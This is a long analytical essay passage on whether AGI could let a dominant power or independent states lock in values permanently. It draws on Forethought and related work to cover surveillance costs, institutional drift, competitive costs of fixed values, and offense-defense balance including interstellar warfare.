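Computing is not clearly cheaper now. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, gives a range of $1.49 to $6.98 an hour for the H100, a later Nvidia chip. Amazon charges $5.97 for H100s that customers book and pay for in advance. An H100 does about three times as much work as an A100, so two and a half of them roughly match the original eight chips, at a cost of about $4 to $17 an hour. (The comparison is rough, because prices depend heavily on the length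 and type of contract.)

Chip rents have risen recently. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that since October 2024 the median hourly price has risen from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest chips, and from $1.35 to $1.60 for a group that includes the A100 and H100. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in H100 rents and attributes it to rapidly growing demand from AI companies and their customers.

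*AGI and Lock-in* cites estimates that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If a world government spent 1% of today's world output, about $1.1 trillion a year, it could provide a watcher for everyone once the price fell about 640-fold from a starting point of $10 an hour. That would take about 11 years at the fastest of those rates and 36 at the slowest. AGI might shorten the wait by speeding up research and making the world richer. A shortage of chips, or of power to run them, might lengthen it.

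A government could do much of its surveillance for far less money, because simple software could scan most of the footage and pass on only what looked suspicious. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, Stanley (2025), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, imagines an America with police officers and guards on every block and in every park and shop. Stanley thinks this won't happen because nobody wants to pay people to watch places where almost nothing happens, but warns that a machine equivalent may be coming.

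Many of the cameras a dominant power would need to watch its population are already in place. China has more than 600 million, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026). The article describes Lao Duan, who was blacklisted for unpaid loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised his face at a junction, and a billboard displayed his name and identity number and labelled him untrustworthy. The United States had about 70 million cameras in 2018, according to a court brief by employees of AI companies that *I want the deal that the US government got* quotes. The employees argue that the devices and data for watching a whole population continuously already exist.

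People can still refuse to help a government. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) discusses a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its AI for mass surveillance. A dominant institution with its own loyal AI would not face such refusals.

Watching other AI systems may be harder than watching people, because a loyal AI might not understand what a more capable one was doing. The institution might have to stay at the frontier of AI, or ban systems more capable than its own.

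### How confident its designers are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that people could preserve a record of values and that a dominant institution could fend off challengers. They are somewhat less certain that developers could align AGI and that it would stay aligned. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They think an institution could probably eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to.

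They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve it by stagnating. To last for trillions of years, it would have to leave the Earth and survive physical events that nobody can yet predict. Setting aside the possibility of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They are more confident that this is at least plausible, and say its feasibility deserves a probability of at least 20%. These estimates concern whether someone could build such a society, not whether anyone will.

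The essay *Until the Stars Burn Out* expresses more doubt that lock-in could last for very long periods. If the average chance that lock-in ends in any given year is *k*, its expected length is (1/*k*) − 1 years. The essay's guess for *k*, roughly a 50% confidence interval, is between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100,000. Lock-in would almost certainly last a million years at the lowest value of *k*, but would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting that long at the highest.

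Little evidence supports either end of the range. The high end is based on the 99.999% reliability that engineers aim for in telephone and computer systems. As the essay notes, that figure measures how much of the year a system is working, not the chance that it will fail permanently. The essay describes the low end as something of a wild guess.

### Weaknesses of a single centre

A central body that interprets the values can settle unclear cases for the whole institution. If each part interpreted them separately, the parts might gradually diverge and split into hostile factions. But a central interpreter is also a single point of failure, since loyal systems would carry out its mistakes. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling. This would help if one of them went wrong, but not if they all had the same flaw.

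*AGI and Lock-in* names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could protect itself from attack, because some hacks might cause worldwide damage only if power is highly centralised. Keeping a thousand identical copies of a system protects against earthquakes, but a hacker who can break into one can probably break into the rest. The institution could use several independently designed systems instead, though it would be harder to ensure they all had the same goals.

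Size might also be a problem. *Until the Stars Burn Out* suggests that larger systems may have more points of failure and find it harder to keep common goals over great distances, although a sufficiently intelligent AI could decide not to expand for that reason. By contrast, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if every group of colonists sets out with stable values, each could keep them without contact with the others. If two groups later met and disagreed about how to apply the values, they could use a procedure their founders had set in advance.

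Hanson's doubt that long-lived organisations keep their aims also applies here. The design addresses the known causes of drift in human organisations, but nobody has ever run an institution this way, so it might drift for other reasons.

### A dominant power can change its mind

Even if the design worked perfectly, it wouldn't necessarily freeze anyone's values, because a world republic could use it to protect laws that its citizens can still amend. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that they repealed a particular law, that law would have an even chance of being repealed within about 7,000 years, even if nothing ever threatened the republic.

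It might be hard to keep such a republic both stable and open. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that aims to stay in power, obey its population, and interfere little with what people believe. If a new technology led the population to want a different institution, the existing one would have to give up one of these aims. A republic that put staying in power first would stop being revisable at that point, even if it kept holding elections.

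A ruler could also continue to hold elections but make sure they changed nothing. Forethought thinks the subjects of a dictator with AGI would probably support the regime, because the dictator would have designed them to. If citizens were certain never to rebel, the dictator would not need to watch them.

Dictators can change their minds, but Forethought thinks a world dictator would be less likely to reflect on moral questions than someone who has to answer critics, and might want to entrench his power indefinitely. *Until the Stars Burn Out* points out that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make a ruler more consistent. An AI that maintains some state of affairs as a means to another goal may drop it if it finds a better one. The essay compares this to factory farming, which humans might end because technology makes it unnecessary or because they decide it is wrong.

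### Lock-in escape velocity

At the start, a government wouldn't need a complete design for keeping its values fixed. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on indefinitely. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

If the first period lasts 10 years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods cover more than a million years. With a 95% chance of surviving each period, the government has about a 42% chance of surviving all 17. If every period lasted 10 years, it would have almost no chance of lasting a million years. Even with doubling, its chance of surviving the 37 periods needed to pass a trillion years is only about 15%. To have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, the government would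 have to reduce the risk in each period as well as lengthen the periods.

A group's goals might also become more specific over time, if it first secures only its own position and chooses particular laws later. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that people reluctant to settle their values at the outset could do so gradually over hundreds of years, with no single moment of lock-in. They could also improve their technology and spread the cost over that time.

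Leaders might take the early steps toward lock-in without intending it. If AGI greatly sped up technological and political change, they might have to make their government much more stable just for it to last the rest of their lives. Once they had set up central enforcement and a way of vetting essential AI systems, making the government more stable still might take little extra effort. MacAskill therefore thinks that the point of no return could come before anyone has the technology for permanent lock-in. He thinks the American founders may turn out to have passed it. Their liberal values have survived in modified form for about 250 years, and they might last far longer if the United States reached superintelligence first and AGI then enforced institutions based on them.

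### What a state could do without ruling the world

A state doesn't need to be dominant to automate its army or take most of the other measures against internal drift. With AGI, it could store its founders' minds, correct errors, keep copies across its territory, reset its judges and put decisions to a vote. The copies of Stalin could have run the Soviet Union without conquering any other country. A state could also watch its own population if it had enough computing power.

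Dominance matters mainly for measures that apply to people outside a power's own territory. Only a dominant power could unilaterally stop everyone else from building dangerous weapons, settling unclaimed space or developing better AI. A smaller state could keep its own AI systems away from an argument that might corrupt them, but it couldn't stop foreigners from inventing the argument or broadcasting it.

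A few of the domestic measures would also be much safer for a dominant power, because a state with active rivals might fall behind if it took them. These include ending philosophical research, halting technological change, and using less capable AI because its goals are steadier.

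## Whether fixed values put their holder at a disadvantage

The case for suppressing rivals assumes that a power with fixed values grows more slowly, or fights less well, than rivals without them. Whether this is true depends on whether the power fixes only its final aims, the things it wants for their own sake, or also its methods of achieving them. For example, a constitution that guarantees every citizen a comfortable life fixes an aim, while one that guarantees every citizen a job also fixes a method, because the state must then employ people even where machines would do better.

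The second constitution could become very expensive. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) expects human labour to be wildly uncompetitive once AGI exists. He thinks that keeping it economically important in the long run would require massive constraints on competition. But human values might still be competitive, because workers can serve values that are not their own. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. AI systems could likewise earn money and fight wars for a state, which could spend the proceeds on its citizens.

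### Copying a rival's methods

Carlsmith discusses the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that agents with good values have no inherent competitive disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do. For example, a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible might compete with an AI that wants only paperclips. Both need energy, factories and weapons, and can get them in the same ways. They differ only in what they ultimately use these resources for. If the assumption holds for a state's values, the state can keep those values forever and still adopt every useful invention.

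Human societies have found it difficult to adopt new methods without changing their values. People who took up farming, for example, became more accepting of hierarchy. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AI to be different because, once developers can align AGI, its values will constrain its behaviour much less than people's values constrain theirs.

Some aims may still be harder to give to an AI than others. A company that wants clicks might build a capable system sooner than one that wants its AI to do good, because clicks are easier to measure than goodness. Carlsmith calls this kind of disadvantage an alignment tax, and separates it from disadvantages that come from the content of the values. Better alignment techniques could remove the alignment tax, but a state whose values forbid lying would still have to compete without lying.

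### Saving more than rivals do

Fixed aims might even be an advantage. *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano 2014) describes a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls some resources also controls whatever those resources produce. If everyone reinvests all their income, total wealth grows but each set of values keeps the same share of it. If some people spend part of their income on other things, their share falls, and people with very patient values eventually control most of the world's resources.

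Suppose capital earns 5% a year. One power reinvests all of its income, and the others spend a fifth of theirs, so their wealth grows by only 4% a year. If the first power starts with 1% of the world's resources, it will have as much as all the others combined after about 480 years.

Christiano says this model fits today's world badly, mainly because the most important resources are people, and nobody controls what the next generation will value. The owner of 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of world output, since most of the rest goes to workers. Governments tax that income, and when the owner dies, the managers who take over have slightly different values.

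Machine intelligence could let owners choose the values of new machines, collect the income from their labour, and leave their property to a manager who shared their values exactly. Governments might still redistribute wealth, but Christiano thinks machines could win political representation, and those that shared an owner's values would then have a say in tax policy. He finds the argument plausible but far from certain.

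In the model, the advantage comes from patience rather than fixed values, but fixed values give a state more reason to be patient. A state that expects its successors to have different aims has little reason to save for them. If it can count on them to share its aims, it can put off spending for as long as saving is worthwhile. Fixed values don't help in this way if the state cares mostly about people alive today.

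### What a permanent 1% costs

A small disadvantage can do unlimited damage only if it can compound without limit, and growth will eventually run out of resources. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill writes that the solar system could offer a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. A galaxy of 100 billion stars like the Sun would therefore offer about 10^20 times as much.

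Imagine that two powers start equal in an economy that will grow by a factor of 10^20 and then stop. One of them diverts 1% of its growth to its values throughout, so that when its rival grows by 5% a year, it grows by 4.95%. At the end, the ratio of its resources to its rival's is

(10^20)^(−0.01) = 10^(−0.2) ≈ 0.63,

which gives it about 39% of the total. The result is the same whether growth takes a thousand years or a million. If the economy grew by a factor of 10^24 instead, the ratio would be 0.58. Larger diversions are much more costly:

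| Share of growth diverted | Final ratio to the rival | Final share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.63 | 39% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 50% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |

A head start can offset some of this disadvantage. A power that begins with ten times its rival's resources can divert 5% of its growth and still end up with as much as its rival.

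The power could also avoid the loss entirely by waiting. If it does exactly what its rival does until expansion ends, it will have half of everything, and it can then use its half as it likes, provided nobody can take it. Meanwhile it only has to remember what it wants. Its spacecraft already need an enormous amount of data to navigate, mine and build factories. If instructions about its final aims add a billionth to that data, they will hardly slow the craft down, and error correction can keep them intact. The instructions might even be just to obey orders that arrive later.

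Some values can't be deferred, though. A constitution that protects citizens' rights has to protect them during the expansion too. The burden may still be small if it takes a fixed amount of resources, because that amount becomes a smaller and smaller share of a growing economy. For example, keeping the whole Earth as a home for humans would use about a billionth of the solar system's energy. But Carlsmith points out that a need to protect frail biological humans could be a weakness that rivals don't share. An enemy who could destroy the Earth might win large concessions, even from a power that could lose a thousand empty star systems with little harm.

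### When the first to arrive takes everything

Waiting works only if the power can keep pace with its rivals in the meantime. Keeping pace matters most where a star belongs to whoever reaches it first. Suppose two powers *d* light-years apart set out at the same time, and one is slower by a small fraction *s*. In empty space, the slower power arrives first only at stars within a ball roughly *d*/*s* light-years across.

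If the powers start 10 light-years apart and one is 0.1% slower, the region it reaches first is a ball about 10,000 light-years across, roughly a tenth of the width of the Milky Way, and its rival gets everything else. If it is slower by one part in a trillion, the ball is 10 trillion light-years across. Because the universe is expanding, neither power can ever reach galaxies more than some billions of light-years away, so the two would split the reachable galaxies almost evenly. A few extra instructions on board would therefore do no harm, but a heavier cargo or a slightly smaller fuel budget might leave a power with almost nothing.

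A power with fixed values might defeat its own purpose by copying its fastest rival. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A power that wants to fill galaxies with happy people could do the same, but it would destroy resources it wanted to use. This might be worthwhile early on, when burning one galaxy could help it win a thousand others, but not for the last galaxy within reach. The power would therefore stop burning resources at some point and let the locusts have some of what remained.

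A race can waste resources without putting fixed values at a disadvantage. If two powers both want to use the galaxies and each wastes half its resources on speed, both end up poorer, but neither falls behind the other. Both would gain by agreeing to slow down. Carlsmith considers locusts a harder problem because they enjoy the race and would refuse such an agreement.

It is unclear how much locusts would win. Carlsmith says it depends on the physics of space colonisation, in which he is not an expert. In a discussion of Carlsmith's talk, one commenter guesses, without any calculation, that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, but adds that serious countermeasures would be necessary if space combat did not favour defenders enough. Someone would also have to build locusts, or competition would have to produce them.

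The most important race may be for resources within the solar system. *How to make the future better* raises the possibility that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize unclaimed resources there, outgrow everyone else and come to dominate them without a war. A delay of a few months could then harm a state more than thousands of years of slightly slower growth.

### Values that forbid useful practices

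Values can also limit which strategies a power is willing to use. Carlsmith worries that the most competitive strategy might involve a lot of suffering, exploitation or tyranny. A power that wants to prevent suffering could copy such a strategy only by causing suffering itself. It might accept this to bring about a much better future, as a utilitarian would if the benefits outweighed the harm. But if its values absolutely forbid causing suffering, it can't use the strategy. Waiting until after the race to act on its values wouldn't help, because the harm would happen during the race.

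How much a ban disadvantages a state depends on how useful the banned practice is. Suppose a state refuses to copy digital minds and therefore grows half as fast as a rival that copies them freely. By the end of the expansion above, the state would have about ten of the 100 billion stars, and the rival would have the rest. But if the ban slowed growth by only 0.1%, the state would finish with 49% of the stars.

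Nobody knows which practices matter so much that forbidding them would put a holder of fixed values at a serious disadvantage. Assadi suggests that competition might lead digital minds to take more joy in their work, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. A ban on making them suffer would be no disadvantage if happy minds work best, but it could ruin a competitor that kept to it if frightened minds work better.

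Countries today often give up some efficiency without disappearing. For example, Assadi notes that many restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear energy is generally safer and more of it could make them more competitive. However, he warns that this freedom may be temporary. Incomes are now far above subsistence, but growth in income per person must eventually stop if there is a limit to the wealth people can get from given resources. If the population then kept growing, people might again have too little to spare for such choices. Carlsmith similarly argues that liberal democracy's success over the past century or so is weak evidence that it can beat every political system anyone might try.

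### What it costs to prevent drift

The disadvantages described so far come from what the values demand, so a power would face them even if it planned to adopt new values next century. Guarding against drift takes additional resources. Rivals who don't mind if their values change can save those resources, as Carlsmith notes.

Some precautions require few resources. If a state refers one decision in a thousand to a panel of 11 AI systems and leaves the rest to single systems, it needs about 1% more computing. In the worst case, this might slow its growth by 1%. It could reduce the extra computing further by using the panel only for decisions that might affect its values.

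A state that tests new AI designs for a fixed period before using them lags behind its rivals, but it doesn't keep falling further behind. If better designs double everyone's output each year and the state tests each one for six months, its output stays about 30% lower than its rivals' because it grows at the same rate. A state that refuses new designs altogether falls further behind with every improvement its rivals make. The six-month delay could still be disastrous if it comes just when others are claiming the solar system.

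In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a very rich society might find it worthwhile to spend some of its wealth on stability, especially if its people wouldn't gain much from being richer. This shows that a society could have enough wealth to stay stable, but not that it could keep up with its rivals. A country could be content with a hundredth of the world's resources while a more expansionist neighbour acquired the rest.

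Refusing to think about certain questions can do a state more harm than it appears to. A state that only wants people to revere its religion can still use the best available astronomy, but one that also insists that the Sun goes round the Earth will have trouble sending ships to Mars. Similarly, a state that bans philosophy to protect its aims may also stop people from correcting mistaken beliefs about how to achieve them.

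Carlsmith suggests that less reflective or less cautious agents might have a competitive advantage, even if they are making mistakes by their own standards. If so, a hard-frozen state could beat one that stops to reconsider its values.

Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* describes a way to avoid this handicap. People would take as long as they liked to decide what they wanted, while AI systems earned money for them and defended them. They would then tell the systems how to use the resources gained. A state with revisable values could compete as well as one with fixed values if it could rely on its AI and nobody manipulated its deliberations from outside.

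Competition might also be useful because it weeds out groups whose thinking goes wrong. In a comment on the piece, Christiano contrasts the view that a few groups would go wrong with the more pessimistic view that nearly all would, in which case progress would depend on competition. He sees little empirical evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread. But if the pessimists are right, a power sheltered from competition is more likely to lock in a mistake.

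### Which aims are cheap to keep

Some of the goals that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI could preserve would put their holder at a small or large disadvantage, depending on the details. Always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted is a small disadvantage if those people mainly cared about the distant future. Reverence for a religion hinders its followers very little if it requires only temples and prayers. But if the religion forbids everyone, including AI systems, to work one day in seven, and growth falls by a seventh as a result, its followers will finish the expansion with about 1/720 of what a rival that started out equally strong has.

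Democratic decision-making puts a state at little disadvantage if citizens vote on general aims and AI systems do the rest. The disadvantage would be severe if citizens had to approve every move in a war. A ban on certain weapons does a state little harm if it has other ways to defend itself, but could be fatal if it doesn't. If the aim is that nobody anywhere should have those weapons, the state also has to influence its rivals, whatever the effect on its own growth.

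### What is left for an enforcer

If fixed values put their holder at almost no disadvantage, the holder will not gradually fall behind its rivals, and it doesn't need anyone to restrain their growth. It might still want protection from a sudden attack, but so would a power whose values kept changing.

The effect of a small but permanent disadvantage is harder to judge. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* raises the possibility that star systems will be easy to defend. If they are, a power that had a 1% disadvantage throughout the expansion could keep its 39% share without an enforcer. If resources kept changing hands, its share would continue to shrink, though perhaps slowly enough to leave time for other remedies.

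If the disadvantage is large, the power may lose nearly everything before the expansion ends, so any remedy has to come early. An agreement might be enough if the power's rivals also dislike the race. Against locusts, the power would need a big enough head start, a defence they couldn't break, or someone able to stop them.

In every case, the disadvantage depends on how much a holder gives up compared with its rivals. Ten powers that each give up a tenth of their growth for different religions will keep their relative positions as long as they all give up the same share. But if a newcomer with no religion starts out level with them and gives up no growth, each of the ten will finish the expansion with about a hundredth of what the newcomer has.

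## Independent powers that cannot be conquered

A power that has fallen behind its rivals can keep what it has without an enforcer only if they can't take it by force. Forethought discusses defence dominance, a condition that would protect such a power because holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. If this remained true up to and beyond technological maturity, several powers could stay in balance forever, and conquest would no longer replace one regime with another.

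### Attack and defence in international relations

The idea comes from the study of relations between states. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) examined how states that only want to be safe can threaten one another. No authority stands above them, so a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, and they arm in response. Jervis argued that the problem is milder when defence has the advantage over attack. It is also milder when defensive forces look different from offensive ones, because neighbours can then tell a cautious state from an aggressive one. Both conditions depend on geography and technology.

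Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, in a 1998 article that Forethought cites, measure the offense-defense balance as the amount an attacker would have to spend on forces to take territory, divided by the amount the defender has spent on holding it. The higher this ratio, the further a power can fall behind and still be safe. A power that gives up a tenth of its growth ends up with about a hundredth of its rival's resources. If both spend the same share on arms, it is safe only if the ratio is above 100. A power that gives up half its growth would need a ratio above 10 billion.

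A large defensive advantage also saves money. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to keep the peace. As attack becomes easier, they do worse at first and then somewhat better, so an intermediate balance is worst for them.

### When an attack pays

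Suppose two equal powers each hold half of all resources. If one attacks, it wins with probability *q*, the war destroys a fraction *c* of everything, and the winner takes whatever is left. A power that values resources linearly, so that twice as many stars are worth twice as much to it, attacks only if

*q*(1 − *c*) > 1/2.

If a power that already has 50% of everything started a war it had a 60% chance of winning, and the war destroyed 30% of everything, it would end up with 42% on average. If the war destroyed only 10%, the attacker would expect 54%, so it would attack. The break-even loss is about 17%, or about 44% for a power with a 90% chance of winning. A war that destroyed more than half of everything would leave even a power that was certain to win with less than it started with.

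So a power can make itself safe by being hard to defeat or by making war very destructive. Nuclear-armed states rely mainly on the second. They can't stop a large missile attack, but they can devastate the attacker in return.

A power has less reason to go to war if it values each extra star less than the one before. If the value of its resources grows only with their square root, war is worthwhile only with at least a 71% chance of winning, even if the fighting destroys nothing. Assadi notes that people today generally get less from extra wealth the richer they are, but that this is a contingent fact about human psychology and may change. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would value every extra star equally.

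The condition also assumes that a power doesn't care what its rival does with the other half. Suppose instead that it thinks each star in its rival's hands does harm equal to a fraction *v* of the good that the star would do in its own. It then attacks if

(1 − *c*) × [*q* − (1 − *q*)*v*] > (1 − *v*)/2.

A 60% chance of winning and a 30% loss deterred the indifferent power, but this power attacks under the same conditions if *v* is above about 0.36. If *v* is 1, it attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 50%, unless the war would destroy everything. Ten powers that each want to practise their own religion at home could therefore coexist much more safely than ten that each want to stamp out heresy everywhere.

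Leaders act on what they believe about *q* and *c*, and they may be wrong. In 1914 several European governments planned for quick offensive victories, but trenches and machine guns favoured the defenders. Strong defences can defeat such an attack without deterring it, and a war can bring down regimes even when no side conquers another. The strain of the First World War helped destroy the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian empires.

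### A peace that has to last

A balance that keeps the peace this century has to keep it in every later century too. If the chance that an attack becomes profitable is 1% per century, peace has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 centuries and about a 4 in 100,000 chance of lasting 1,000. Peace is even harder to keep among more powers. Ten powers form 45 pairs, so if any pair could start a war, each pair would have to be about 45 times safer to give the same odds of peace as two powers alone.

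Past defensive advantages have not lasted nearly this long. Forethought mentions castles and trench warfare, which protected defenders until new weapons overcame them. But if invention slowed, and the risk of peace ending was 1% in the first century and halved every century after that, peace would have about a 98% chance of lasting forever.

Technological maturity would also make an offensive advantage permanent, because if the best possible weapons beat the best possible defences, nobody could invent a better defence later. Political changes could still upset the balance after invention stops. For example, three powers might together conquer a fourth that none of them could ever conquer alone.

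### War between two galaxies

In his 2025 essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in detail that war in space mostly favours the defender. He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart and each controlled by a single civilisation. The two civilisations are about equally strong and technologically mature, and nothing travels faster than light. Millidge concludes that the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender, and would probably lose more in the war than it could gain by colonising what was left. He warns that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about specific points.

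Rob Wiblin, who presents the analysis in a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, considers three kinds of weapon. Laser beams would arrive without warning, because no signal could outrun them. If lasers all over a galaxy fired at one planet together, they might deliver 10^35 watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond. But the attackers would have to aim using light that was 2.5 million years old, and the beams would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could still hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but a habitat that changed course at random could be almost anywhere by then.

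The attackers could instead launch projectiles at close to the speed of light. These could carry sensors and steer towards a target as they approached. However, they would arrive later than the light from their launch, so the defenders might see them coming. The defenders could then use lasers to push each projectile slightly off course so that it missed, without having to destroy it.

Invasion ships must also slow down when they arrive. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Millidge explains that they would have to carry fuel for braking and spend energy accelerating that fuel. If it took nine tonnes of fuel to stop one tonne of ship, the attackers would have to launch ten tonnes for every tonne that arrived. The exhaust would point at the defenders for thousands of years and reveal the fleet. Magnetic sails could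 slow the ships without fuel, but the drag would make them glow.

A well-prepared civilisation would avoid living near stars. It would extract their hydrogen and spread it among billions of habitats on random orbits, each with enough fuel for billions of years. It would also build a vast network of sensors, keep hidden weapons for retaliation, and destroy any self-replicating probes that got in. Wiblin says this would use energy somewhat less efficiently than collecting it around stars, but would make the civilisation almost impossible to wipe out from a distance. He expects the universe to end up divided, with each galaxy belonging to whoever settled it first.

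Some values would make this defence difficult. For example, a society whose constitution tied it to the Earth couldn't move its home out of danger. A society that did disperse would have to keep the same values in billions of habitats, many of them thousands of light-years apart.

### How well the case holds up

An unsigned critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, finds several errors in the essay's physics but thinks its conclusion is probably right. One of its main objections is that light beams spread out. The radius of the spot that a laser makes is about

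*r* = 1.22 × *λL*/*D*,

where *λ* is the wavelength, *L* is the distance and *D* is the width of the mirror. The critique says that Millidge assumes mirrors about 1,000 km wide. With a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, such a mirror would make a spot about 29 million km in radius in Andromeda, instead of a few hundred.

By the same formula, an array of mirrors about 100 million km across, less than the distance from the Earth to the Sun, could reduce the radius to 300 km. The critique's estimate of the necessary width is over a hundred times larger, which would make sense for a longer wavelength or a smaller target. The spreading matters much less to the defenders because they fire over far shorter distances.

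The critique also objects that deflecting projectiles would take a lot of energy, about 10^20 joules for one of a million tonnes. But at 90% of the speed of light, that projectile would carry about 10^26 joules. The defenders would use roughly a millionth of the energy the attackers had used to accelerate it, so they might hold out against an enemy with far more resources. They would still have to spot every dangerous projectile in time.

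A harder objection to answer is that the essay comes close to assuming its conclusion by making the two sides equal. Millidge accepts that a mature civilisation could destroy a young one in a first strike using few resources, and every civilisation is young at some point. Wiblin notes that humanity lives on one planet, whose orbit is predictable for billions of years. He thinks we could almost certainly have backups on random orbits around the Sun within 1,000 years. Until then, states would live within a few thousand kilometres of one another, perhaps with AGI, and the advantages defenders have between galaxies would not help them. This is also when Forethought expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest.

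Even in a mature civilisation, defending a star system against its neighbours would be harder than defending a galaxy. The longest possible warning of a projectile is the difference between its travel time and that of light:

| Distance | At 90% of light speed | At 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years (the nearest star to the Sun) | 170 days | 15 days |
| 100,000 light-years (across the Milky Way) | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
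| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

Even at the shortest of these distances, lasers would struggle to hit moving targets. By the time a shot arrived, the attackers' information would be 8.4 years old. A habitat that had changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of that period could be 265,000 km from where they expected. A beam from a 1,000 km mirror would cover a spot about 50 km in radius, so they would need about 30 million shots to cover everywhere the habitat might be. A planet couldn't dodge this way. So defence against attack from a neighbouring star seems plausible for people in scattered habitats, but doubtful for people on planets.

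No defence would help if someone could destroy the whole galaxy. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, mentions self-replicating machines, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might turn ordinary matter into more of itself on contact) and vacuum decay (a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light). Stone argues that with many independent actors and enough time, someone would almost inevitably cause such a disaster unless an extremely widespread and effective system of government prevented it. For example, if each of a million star systems had a one in a trillion chance per year of causing one, the chance of a disaster within a million years would be about 63%.

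A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* replies that people could defend themselves against most of these dangers, including self-replicating machines, and that the others depend on shaky assumptions about physics. The reply seems good for the machines. But if someone could trigger vacuum decay, each power's survival would depend on all the others choosing not to. An enforcer would have a clear advantage if it could watch everyone capable of triggering it.

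### Who gets the stars

Forethought describes several ways groups might divide up star systems before strong defences made the division permanent. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would end up with nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. For example, the United States has about 4% of the world's people but produces about a quarter of its output. If countries bid in proportion to their output, it would get about six times as many stars as it would if every person got an equal share. Governments might also choose a method on principle, but a division based on a misguided principle could be just as permanent.

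The division might happen soon after AGI. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Whoever controlled the launches could settle the division before most people were paying attention to it.

Assadi adds that a defensive advantage might not be enough, because people would also have to be willing to consume less now for benefits in the far future. A group unwilling to do so might spend its wealth at home while less worthy or more patient rivals claimed other stars. Strong defences would then protect the rivals' gains too.

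Defence dominance protects independent powers from conquest, but not from internal drift, foreign propaganda or hackers. One power might freeze its constitution while its neighbour held a referendum every year. Even if every power froze its values, the world as a whole could stay diverse.

One reader of Forethought's summary suggests that natural selection would shape values if several immortal institutions fought one another. Selection could do so only if winners kept replacing losers, and strong defences would prevent that. If defences sometimes failed, a conquest would end local lock-in for the loser, but global lock-in might survive. Suppose ten powers had frozen ten different constitutions and one power conquered another. The remaining constitutions would still come from the original ten. After nine conquests, the one remaining power would be a central enforcer, but its values would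 have been frozen long before it became one.

### Colonists who can't be called back

Independent waves of colonists, as in the example from *AGI and Lock-in*, could permanently rule out any central authority because of the distances involved. If colonists left at 99% of the speed of light and a government on Earth decided ten years later to stop them, a radio message would take 990 years to catch up with them, and a ship would take longer. The colonists might ignore the message, and by the time a fleet arrived they could have built an industrial civilisation with defences. A government that wanted to control them would have to act before they left or send loyal AI systems with them.

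After many such departures, it might be too late for anyone to create a central enforcer. But the colonies would stay independent only if none of them could later conquer the rest. If attackers had the advantage over defenders, one colony might impose its rule on others within its reach, though its orders would still take years or centuries to arrive.

The loss of central authority could help or hinder value lock-in, depending on whether the colonists' values were already fixed when they left. No central government could later make them change fixed values, or freeze everyone's values if they were still open to change.

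### Aliens and the expansion of the universe

Any lock-in might end if Earth's descendants met aliens. Assadi, crediting Finnveden, notes that the problem of competition returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet. This applies to a singleton as much as to independent powers, because the aliens might be at least as strong. If nobody could take occupied territory, each side could keep its values within its own borders. If attack had the advantage, a singleton might organise a common defence more easily than ten rivals could.

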